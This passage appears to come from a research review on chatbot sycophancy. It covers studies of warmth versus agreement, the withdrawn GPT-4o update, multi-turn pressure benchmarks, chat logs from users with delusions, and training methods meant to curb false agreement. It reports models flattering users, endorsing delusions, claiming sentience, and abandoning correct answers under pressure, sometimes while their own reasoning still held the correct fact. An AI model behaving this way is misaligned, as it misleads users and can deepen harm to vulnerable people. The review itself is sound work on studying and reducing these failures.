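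Warning people about sycophancy may not fully protect them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user who suspects that a chatbot is sycophantic and allows for it. In some conditions, this user still drifts into a false belief. If the chatbot is too sycophantic, however, the user quickly notices and becomes sceptical. Real users are not perfectly rational, so the model shows only that the problem can occur without careless reasoning.

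In Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues' *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 students tried to fix faulty machine-learning programs with the help of two chatbots. Both chatbots had the same information about the student's misconceptions, but one agreed with the misconceptions and the other corrected them. With the agreeable chatbot, the students gave up fewer misconceptions, relied more on unhelpful advice and did worse on the task. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference.

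In the paper's example, the correcting chatbot calls the student's message a "great idea" before it points out the misconceptions. Bo and colleagues designed the two chatbots to differ in how much they agreed but to have a similar tone, so this is slight evidence that a chatbot can correct people in a friendly way without getting lower ratings. However, with 24 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference in ratings.

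Agreement alone raised confidence only modestly, by 5.4 points in the number game and 4 points in the political discussions. Both are below the 7 points at which the hypothetical warm chatbot falls behind. But the scales differ, and neither experiment involved a long-held false belief. If a chatbot also argues the user's case, as GPT-4o did for the conspiracy theories, the rise could easily exceed 7 points.

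### Advice that leans towards the user but still informs

A chatbot that agrees too often may still be better than no chatbot. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,510 Americans to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as forecasting a company's earnings or dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to an AI or decided without one. If agreement strengthens people's leanings, talking to the AI should have moved those with opposite leanings further apart.

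Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the side the user already leaned towards. But people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the AI than without it. Their answers to questions with a correct solution were also slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the AI to push people apart.

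Making the chatbot more sycophantic meant it brought people together less, but it did not leave them significantly further apart than people who had no AI, probably because even a slanted reply contains useful facts and some counterarguments. The researchers also looked for signs of the main hope for rapport, that flattery and validation make critical information easier to accept, and found none.

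These participants had little reason to be defensive, because they had formed their leanings on unfamiliar problems minutes earlier. A chatbot that endorses a false belief outright also gives less useful information than one that lists three reasons for a choice and two against it.

### Why satisfaction can't show that rapport is working

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the agreeable AI's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to use it again. Each person rated only one AI, so they did not choose between the two. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people each discuss a personal problem with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging AI, without telling them which was which. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. They were more likely than the others to say their chosen AI understood them best, but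 no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

The three AIs had the same instructions about tone, so people seem to have felt understood because the AI agreed with them. Feeling understood is a central part of rapport, so the agreeable AI would score high on a rapport questionnaire. The chatbot that expressed sympathy and then agreed that the Earth is flat might also score high.

In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues also assigned 1,364 people to one of the three AIs or to none. People who talked to the agreeable AI felt increasingly understood by it, but they ended up no more intellectually humble than people who talked to the neutral one (a standardized effect of 0.01). The agreeable AI rarely tested their openness by correcting them, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit when an AI builds rapport and then disagrees.

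Ratings can also fail to reflect large differences in accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions and had a simulated user repeatedly push for a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version, 44.7% for a mildly sycophantic one and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic one.

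The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions. People rated the accurate version as the least respectful and least satisfying. Its respect score was 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. Ratings of the other three did not differ significantly, even though one was right 60% of the time under pressure and another only 9%.

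Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, and the policy questions had no correct answers, so people were not knowingly choosing false answers. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked the accurate version because it was blunt. If so, a warmer version could be just as accurate without getting poor ratings.

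More agreement doesn't always please people. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. A low rating can therefore mean that a chatbot was too blunt or too flattering, and a high one that it corrected people kindly or not at all.

Suppose users give any chatbot 4.5 out of 5 when it agrees with their mistake and 3.5 when it corrects them. A chatbot that agrees with 40 of every 100 mistaken users and corrects the rest will average 3.9, and one that agrees with only 10 will average 3.6, even though users like both chatbots' corrections equally. A developer who trains on these averages will reward the first chatbot for agreeing with more mistakes. To learn anything about warmth from the ratings, the developer would have to compare only those given when the two chatbots corrected the same mistakes.

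## Deployed systems and long conversations

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o because trial users liked it, then withdrew it within days because it was too agreeable. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process at the time. A test that asks only single questions can still miss the problem, because people talk to chatbots for many turns and rapport takes time to build. In longer tests, models that correct a false belief at first often endorse it later.

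### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback when trying to improve the model's default personality. The resulting replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

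The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory from earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Giving users' ratings more weight can make training favour false agreement, even if nobody has decided to reward it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main training signal gives a correct reply 10 points and an agreeable but false reply 8, while users' ratings give them 5 and 8. If the ratings count half as much as the main signal, the correct reply scores higher, 12.5 to 12. If they count equally, the false reply scores higher, 16 to 15.

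OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account reports a test that removes one change at a time, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

OpenAI's automated test results for the update looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, as one would expect if people enjoy agreement. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

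The episode is better evidence about training on approval than about warmth. OpenAI changed the model's personality, rewards, memory and data together, and did not report how often the new version endorsed false beliefs. A version with the same friendly manner but without the new reward signal might have been much less sycophantic.

### The same claim fifty times

In a 2026 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona studied a very simple form of pressure, repetition. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*). They tested seven models, all now old.

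Each model gave 5,000 replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed the false statement in four of them (0.08%), and GPT-3.5 did so in about 615 (12.3%). Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate was 3.1%, and the other four models were below 1.5%. These figures include some replies that rejected the statement but introduced another serious error, so they don't measure agreement alone.

GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements in its first replies and 18 by the fiftieth repetition. A single-question test would have missed most of this change, and the average of 12.3% understates the rate at the end of the conversations.

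The average also obscures how GPT-3.5's responses to individual statements varied over time. It consistently rejected most statements and consistently accepted a few. It switched between accepting and rejecting others, sometimes from early on and sometimes after a period of steady rejection.

Suppose 100 users each bring a different false claim to a model. One model always accepts 10 of the claims and always rejects the other 90, while another accepts each claim in 5 of 50 replies. Both accept claims 10% of the time on average, but the first never endorses the mistakes of 90 users, while the second endorses every user's mistake at some point, and whether its last reply is a correction depends on when the user stops. In *Study*, a University of Arizona press release, Kelley quotes the senior author, Marvin Slepian, as warning that people who relied on such a model for an important decision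 might act or not act "based simply on chance". To tell the two models apart, researchers would have to report how many conversations contained an endorsement, how often the model changed its answer and what its final answer was.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tried 33 increasingly hostile messages, ending in insults. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 affirmed false claims in 22.2% of its replies to these messages. But many of the replies were sarcastic, and the raters agreed with each other less about this model than about any other.

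Finally, the researchers showed each model its own false replies in a new conversation. Four of the seven models corrected all of theirs, which suggests that the earlier conversation, rather than ignorance, had caused those errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four false replies, but that is too few to say much about the model.

### A simulated user who argues back

In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 simulated a user more lifelike than one who repeats a sentence 50 times. The simulated user was mistaken, confident and puzzled by disagreement. For up to 25 turns, it answered the tested model's latest reply with a new argument, and it could choose from 23 kinds of fallacy or simply disagree. The conversation ended if the tested model stated the false belief as a general truth, which the researchers call a collapse. The table shows the percentage of conversations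 that had collapsed by turns 5 and 25. Each model had 100 conversations about factual mistakes and 100 about stereotypes.

| Model | Facts, by turn 5 | Facts, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

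The first reply failed to give the correct answer in 2 to 8 of the 100 factual conversations, depending on the model. In the other collapses, the model first answered correctly and later agreed with the user. In one conversation, the user believed that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically, and held to this until the twelfth turn, when it gave in.

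The models resisted stereotypes better than factual mistakes. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers explicitly train models not to endorse stereotypes, but don't train them in the same way to defend a fact against a persistent user.

These percentages look far worse than those of Rodriguez and colleagues partly because they count conversations rather than replies. If a model had an independent 5% chance of collapsing in each reply, 72% of its 25-turn conversations would contain a collapse (1 − 0.95^25). The simulated user was also harder to resist than a fixed script. When the researchers used prepared messages, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed in 20% of conversations within five turns, compared with 50% in the full test. Because each conversation stopped at the first collapse, the test didn't measure whether a model would have returned to the right answer.

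Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, simulated the user, and was one of the tested models, so its own score may be biased. A human labelled 100 of the replies and agreed with Claude's verdict on 88.

The result most relevant to rapport is that the tested model's position weakened in 44.3% of the turns in which the simulated user appealed to emotion, compared with 25.6% for appeals to credibility, 20.0% for faulty logic and 21.6% for plain disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models similarly made the most extra mistakes when users were sad. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, and may have turned to emotion when the model's position was already weakening. A user who appeals to emotion also does not necessarily feel understood by the model.

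Some models write out their reasoning before they reply. This reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses that the researchers could check, depending on the model and the type of question. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning about the traffic lights described agreement as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes the same pattern in conversations with eight turns of pressure, where the reasoning stayed correct while the final answer became wrong. More factual knowledge would probably not prevent such collapses, since the reasoning already contained the correct fact.

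### Chat logs from people with delusions

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 real users who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They found these users through a public survey, a support group called the Human Line Project, and referrals from journalists. They excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so everyone in the sample had the problem they were studying. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

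The researchers defined 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing affection. Another AI model applied the codes to 391,562 messages. In a check of 560 messages, its codes matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots claimed or implied they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and in 37.5% they attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas. One chatbot, for instance, said a user's insight was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

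Moore and colleagues also report signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but this figure combines validation with endorsement. It includes the 36.3% of messages that restated what the user had said to show understanding. Counsellors who use motivational interviewing do this deliberately, and restating a claim does not necessarily mean endorsing it.

All 19 users expressed friendship or a sense of partnership with the chatbot. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long on average. Attachment may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express it. If rapport did prolong these conversations, it had the effect its advocates hope for, but it kept users talking to a chatbot that often endorsed their delusions.

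### Who influences whom

Chat logs alone can't easily show whether a chatbot strengthens a delusion or merely repeats it. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for an answer in the order of the messages, using nearly the same logs. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades with every turn:

influence after t turns = initial strength × 0.5^(t ÷ half-life)

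The users' influence on the chatbots had an initial strength of 5.68 (in log-odds) and a half-life of 0.46 turns. The chatbots' influence on the users started weaker, at 1.25, but faded more slowly, with a half-life of 0.81 turns. After one turn, the users' influence had fallen to about 1.26 and the chatbots' to about 0.53. After three turns, they had fallen to about 0.06 and 0.10. Both influences almost disappeared within a few turns unless new delusional messages renewed them.

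The influence of each side's messages on its own later messages halved about every two and a half turns. The chatbots' influence on their own later messages was the largest on average, and roughly tripled the odds that the next message would endorse a delusion. If this is right, an early endorsement does extra damage because it makes further endorsements more likely. This would also help explain why four of the older models corrected their own errors in a new conversation.

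The model fit the data significantly worse when Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbots' influence on users. This is evidence of a feedback loop but not proof, because something outside the logs, such as a week without sleep, could have affected what users wrote. An experiment that reinforced people's delusions would settle the question but would be unethical.

### Newer models in the same conversations

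In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave newer models passages from 18 users' logs and scored each model's next reply. In the original conversations, 86.2% of the scored replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, compared with 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies.

Much of this apparent improvement is regression to the mean, because the researchers chose passages where the original chatbot had behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same passages, its rate was only 50.3%, although it had written most of the original replies. The fall from 50.3% to 15.6% is therefore a fairer estimate of the progress between the two models. Not all other companies' models did as well, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 64.1%.

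Longer conversations made some behaviour worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Adding 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

In these replays, the newer model had to continue a conversation that another model had already led astray, and the user could not respond to what it said. A model that corrected the user at the start might never have reached that point.

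### Why the cases can't give a rate

These three analyses draw on almost the same people, so they are closer to one body of evidence than three. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) studied a larger group, but drew it from the same support group's website. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded 185 reports of harm, about half from users and half from people who knew them. The raters found delusions in 102 reports (55.1%), and in 50 of those (49.0%) the chatbot had affirmed the person's beliefs.

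Chatbots may still affirm far fewer than half of the delusions they encounter. Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot about a delusion. It affirms the delusions of 100 people, 50 of whom come to harm, and challenges the other 900, 50 of whom also come to harm. If all 100 harmed people file a report, half of the reports will describe a chatbot that affirmed the delusion, although it did so for only 10% of users. The 850 people who were challenged and came to no harm have nothing to report.

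The reports could also understate the problem, since many people with delusions don't recognise them, and a brief account may leave out what the chatbot said. The questions on the form may have affected the answers. The most common theme in the delusional cases was a belief that the AI was conscious, and the form's version for friends and relatives asked about this directly.

In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI's sycophantic update came out in April, but so did a feature that let ChatGPT remember other conversations, and the number of users was growing. OpenAI withdrew the update in less than a week, so it can't account for most of these cases by itself.

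Lawsuits are even more selective evidence. Seven suits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 included allegations of addiction, delusions and suicide. These are the plaintiffs' claims, and lawyers quote the messages that support their case.

### What developers measure

Developers could estimate how often users come to harm, because they have the conversations of both users who were harmed and users who weren't. But the results OpenAI and Anthropic reported when they discussed warmth in 2025 measure other things. OpenAI said that making GPT-5 friendlier had not increased sycophancy, but it was comparing two versions of one model on an unpublished test, so the result can't be compared with any others.

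Anthropic's course-correction figures, such as 10% for Opus 4.5, measure how often a model recovers from an earlier model's replies, so higher is better. The 10% does not mean that Opus 4.5 would be sycophantic in 90% of ordinary conversations. The 70% to 85% reductions that Anthropic reported in simulated conversations are relative, so they don't show how often any of the models was sycophantic.

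*DelusionEval* also makes a model continue an old conversation, but it counts bad replies rather than recoveries, so GPT-5.4's 15.6% and Opus 4.5's 10% can't be ranked against each other. In *DelusionEval*, Haiku 4.5 showed relationship-building behaviour, such as expressing affection, in 13.6% of replies, compared with 27.0% for the later Opus 4.7. This fits Anthropic's remark that training Haiku to push back more made it somewhat less warm. But the two models also differ in size and age, and expressing affection is not the same as agreeing with a false belief.

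Comparisons between companies are more reliable when one team runs every model through the same test, as Tang and colleagues did, and as Pulipaka and colleagues did with newer models. Even then, a good result may not carry over to another test or to the company's other models. Grok 4.6 scored best on sycophancy in Pulipaka and colleagues' test, but a version of Grok 4.20 showed more delusional behaviour than any other model in *DelusionEval*.

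## Training objectives that separate warmth from agreement

Most chatbots learn partly from people's approval, which rises both when a reply is kind and when it agrees with them. To encourage kindness without also encouraging agreement, developers need a training objective that treats the two differently. Researchers have tried several, and most reduce false agreement in at least some models. However, some also make models less likely to agree with users who are right, and few of the experiments measured the effect on warmth.

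### How approval comes to reward endorsement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the first detailed evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of replies in which people had already chosen the better one. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the reply matched the user's beliefs, and a statistical model predicted people's choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But people also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

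Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They generated many replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they chose from more replies, some forms of sycophancy became more common and others became less common. The chosen replies were less truthful than those they chose using the same reward model with a request for truthful answers added to its input. So the reward model could identify truthful replies better than it did in its ordinary scoring.

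Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a reward increases endorsement. In the idealised form of reinforcement learning they analyse, training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows with its reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model endorses a false belief in 20% of its replies and corrects it in the rest. If each endorsement earns one point more than any correction and β is 1, each endorsement becomes 2.72 times as likely relative to a correction, so endorsements rise to 40% of replies. If they had started at 1%, they would rise to only 2.7%. The same bias in the reward therefore adds many more endorsements when the model's replies were already mixed.

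In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that endorsing a false belief often received a higher reward than correcting it, and that this shifted behaviour in every setup they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for endorsements, just large enough to keep endorsements from becoming more common than they were before training on that reward. The penalty wouldn't remove a tendency to endorse false beliefs that the model had already learned, and the developer would need to know which beliefs are false.

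People's preference for agreement may be fairly weak. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded replies from three datasets of human preferences. In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other reply in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. The gap was often largest when the user was right, so much of the preference is harmless. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. A developer can therefore reduce the problem by choosing different raters and asking them different questions.

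Training for approval may not be the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. On all three tests, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

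On a test of social sycophancy, scores rose from 41–53% after pretraining to 75–84% after supervised fine-tuning. Part of this rise probably reflects warmth, because the test counts emotional validation. On a test where users challenge correct answers, supervised fine-tuning lowered the scores of all three models. People's ratings could also have had an indirect effect, since developers often take example replies from older chatbots trained on such ratings. Still, the results from Yang and colleagues give developers good reason to check the example replies as well as the ratings.

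The mix of users in training also matters. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model through conversations with simulated users, whose emotional reactions supplied the reward. They varied the share, from 0% to 50%, of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on Reddit posts by people whom the forum had judged to be at fault.

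The original model endorsed 34% of these posters. Training without any validation-seeking users left the rate at 34% to 36%, but each 10-percentage-point increase in their share raised it by 3 to 4 points. The rate rose almost as much for posters who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong (11 points) as for those who didn't ask (13 points). The model couldn't distinguish the users who wanted validation from the rest, so it became more likely to endorse everyone.

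This result is encouraging for warmth, because rewarding the model for making users feel better increased its endorsement of false beliefs only when some users wanted that endorsement. However, the experiment used one main model and simulated users, and real people who hold a false belief often want to hear that they are right.

### Combining scores for warmth and accuracy

A developer could score warmth and accuracy separately and reward both. As an illustrative example, suppose a warm endorsement of the flat Earth scores 0.9 for warmth and 0 for accuracy, and a warm correction scores 0.7 and 1. The correction has a slightly lower warmth score because disagreement is less pleasant to read. If the developer multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, the totals are:

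endorsement = 0.9 × warmth weight

correction = 0.7 × warmth weight + 1 × accuracy weight

The endorsement scores higher than the correction only if 0.2 times the warmth weight is greater than the accuracy weight, so warmth must weigh more than five times as much as accuracy. With equal weights, the correction scores 1.7 and the endorsement 0.9. If the developer instead gives a reply its warmth score only after it passes an accuracy check, the endorsement never scores higher.

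That guarantee depends on the check being right. Suppose it wrongly passes 85% of endorsements as accurate, perhaps because the myth is plausible. With equal weights, the endorsement now averages 0.9 + 0.85 = 1.75, which is higher than the correction's score. The endorsement also scores higher when accuracy is a condition, averaging 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 against 0.7, so in this example improving the check would help more than refining the formula.

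The condition must also require a correct answer to the user's question. If it only rules out false statements, a reply that offers sympathy and ignores the shape of the Earth will pass, and may well score higher for warmth than the correction. The condition can also prevent the model from learning anything from a prompt. Many forms of reinforcement learning compare several replies to the same prompt, and if every reply fails, they all score zero. The developer may need to supply some good replies first.

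In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) tested a reward with several parts, none of which was warmth. For each question, they prepared two sets of evidence that supported opposite answers, and had a supposed authority push one. The reward favoured replies that followed the evidence and stayed close to what the model had said without the pressure. It also favoured correct answers in mathematics and physics, and penalised hedging and siding with the authority.

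The training made answers less sensitive to pressure in every model tested. For Mistral-7B, the average shift between low and high pressure fell from 0.049 to 0.032 on factual questions and from 0.081 to 0.049 on opinions, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a separate test where the prompt suggests an answer, sycophancy fell by up to 17 points. On its own, however, the training produced short, hedging replies, so Mohsin and colleagues first trained the models on good examples and limited how far they could change. The penalty for siding with the authority also applies when the evidence supports the authority, although other parts of the reward work against this.

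Few studies have tested a reward for warmth and correctness together. In a preliminary run, Shi and colleagues rewarded empathy and the model became less honest. They leave the combined reward to future work. Developers probably need to reward both, because Pulipaka and colleagues found that even an accuracy prompt that explicitly allowed warmth made two of four models worse at acknowledging users.

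### Example replies that disagree kindly

A simpler approach is to choose better examples for supervised fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm examples taught only tone. A better set would include many examples in which the user is wrong, and sometimes upset, and the reply corrects them kindly. It would also need examples in which the user is right, or the model might learn to contradict users regardless of whether they are right.

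Shi and colleagues tried something similar with another version of their test-like training examples, in which the tone of each reply depended on the type of prompt. Replies were direct for mathematics, logic and legal questions, professional for medical and safety questions, warm for requests for emotional support, and firm for prompts that invited false agreement. The table shows the results for their three small models. Resistance is the share of cases in which the model didn't go along with the user's view, and the empathy score comes from the counselling test.

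| Model | Resistance before | Resistance after | Empathy before | Empathy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 9.6% | 3.47 | 3.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 3.95 | 3.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3% | 5.6% | 3.55 | 3.58 |

Llama's resistance more than doubled, but all three models still went along with the user in over 90% of cases. For DeepSeek-R1, the firm examples may have contributed nothing, because a version trained on uniformly warm replies to the same prompts also reached 5.6% resistance.

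The researchers chose the tone by dataset, which is probably a weakness. They trained the model on firm replies to mistaken users and warm replies to unhappy ones, but someone who is both mistaken and unhappy needs a reply that is firm and warm. In a later test that added emotional remarks to the questions, Llama's resistance rose from 5.5% to 13.3%, so emotion did not make this model more compliant. Shi and colleagues suggest choosing a tone for each example instead. Nobody appears to have tested a large set of replies that are both warm and corrective.

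### Giving the same verdict with and without the user's belief

Consistency training uses the model's own behaviour as the training target. If a model says that the Earth is round when someone simply asks, it should say the same to someone who thinks the Earth is flat. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions at Google DeepMind. In the first, they recorded the model's answer to a plain question, added a remark such as "I like answer A" to the question, and trained the model to give its original answer. In the second, they trained the model to keep its internal activations the same when they added the remark.

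Both versions reduced sycophancy about equally in Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models. The first did so without lowering scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Training on replies from an older model worked less well overall, probably because the newer model also picked up some of the older one's weaknesses.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four kinds of consistency training on two small models. The models learned to ignore hints but got no better at telling right hints from wrong ones. Before training, they followed both kinds on more than half of the questions they would otherwise have got wrong. Afterwards, they followed both far less often, and right hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

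This loss is fairly small. A user who says "I think it's B" has given no reason, so a model that ignores the remark misses a useful hint at worst. The loss would be serious if the model also ignored the reasons users give.

The second problem is that the training's effect depended on where the hint appeared. Gupta and colleagues always put the hint before the question during training. When they moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence. People often give their opinion last, as in "Is the Earth flat? I think the Earth is flat." A developer would therefore have to vary the position and wording of the belief in training.

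Consistency training can also preserve a model's faults, because it teaches the model to repeat the reference answer even if that answer is sycophantic or mistaken. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments with seven methods on 108 models that researchers had deliberately given various faults. The training suppressed some fragile faults but amplified established sycophancy.

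The first of Irpan and colleagues' methods trains the model to copy its whole reply to the plain question, so a grieving user would get the reply meant for someone who had mentioned no grief. To protect warmth, a developer would have to hold only the verdict fixed and let the rest of the reply respond to the user's feelings. One of the methods that Gupta and colleagues tested comes closer, because it matches how often the model gives a particular answer rather than the exact words. The hints in their tests were about answers rather than feelings, so we don't yet know whether the method works for emotional messages.

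### Yielding to evidence and resisting pressure

A model that never changes its answer will stay wrong when a user rightly corrects it. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to keep correct answers when challenged and give up wrong ones. Two models discussed trivia questions, and at each turn the researchers generated several possible replies and followed the conversation from each. A reply scored higher if it led to more correct answers later. The researchers then trained on equal numbers of pairs in which the better reply rejected a wrong answer and pairs in which it accepted a right one.

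They compared this balanced training with training on only one kind of pair. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over three runs. The first column is the share of cases in which the model adopted misinformation, and the others show its accuracy before and after a user asked "Are you sure?"

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Accuracy before challenge | Accuracy after challenge |
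|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accepting only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resisting only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

The model trained only to resist adopted the least misinformation and hardly changed its answers, but its accuracy was poor from the start and varied widely between runs. Balanced training kept the original accuracy and almost eliminated the drop in accuracy after the challenge. It also raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9% on a test with equal numbers of good and bad attempts at persuasion.

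The balanced models mostly switched answers when the proposed answer seemed more plausible to them than their own, and the other speaker's confidence had little effect. That should help against a user who is merely insistent, but it offers less protection against a plausible myth, and the myths people believe usually are plausible. The models were also trained on trivia debates between models, which lack the emotion of a conversation with a frightened parent.

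*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* found that several common methods made models better at resisting pressure that came without evidence but worse at updating on evidence, or the reverse, even when the training was designed to improve both. The two behaviours relied on overlapping parts of the models, though the amount of overlap varied by model and task. Training that improves both therefore seems possible in some settings, but a developer can't assume that it will work in others.

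### Written principles and character training

A developer can also write down how a chatbot should behave and train it to match. Anthropic writes in its introduction to the constitution for Claude, reproduced in *Claude's Constitution; Anthropic, January 21, 2026* (2026), that the document has a "crucial role" in training and is the final authority on Claude's character. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, under which the facts in an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question, but the model may empathise with the user's reasons for holding a view. This is close to the distinction between validation and endorsement.

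Principles affect a model only through some training procedure. For example, people or other models can write replies that follow the principles, or a judge model can score replies against them. The wording of the judge's instructions matters a great deal, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed when they asked Claude Opus to write scoring rules for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness favoured replies to users that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

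The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each set of rules, and on rules that favoured the opposite of each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with rules favouring the values and 36.9% with rules favouring their opposites, and it was higher with the value in all 20 pairs. For supportiveness, the gap was 6 percentage points. These effects are modest, and the researchers had selected values likely to produce them. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Defining warmth as acknowledging feelings may therefore lead to less inappropriate agreement than defining it as affirming the user's views.

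We can't tell from the companies' published results how well their principles work. In a study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The classifier counted excessive praise as well as unwillingness to disagree, so the 9% isn't a rate of endorsing false beliefs. Anthropic used the findings in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Without a comparison between otherwise identically trained models with and without the constitution, we can't tell how much of Claude's behaviour comes from it.

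### Steering internal traits

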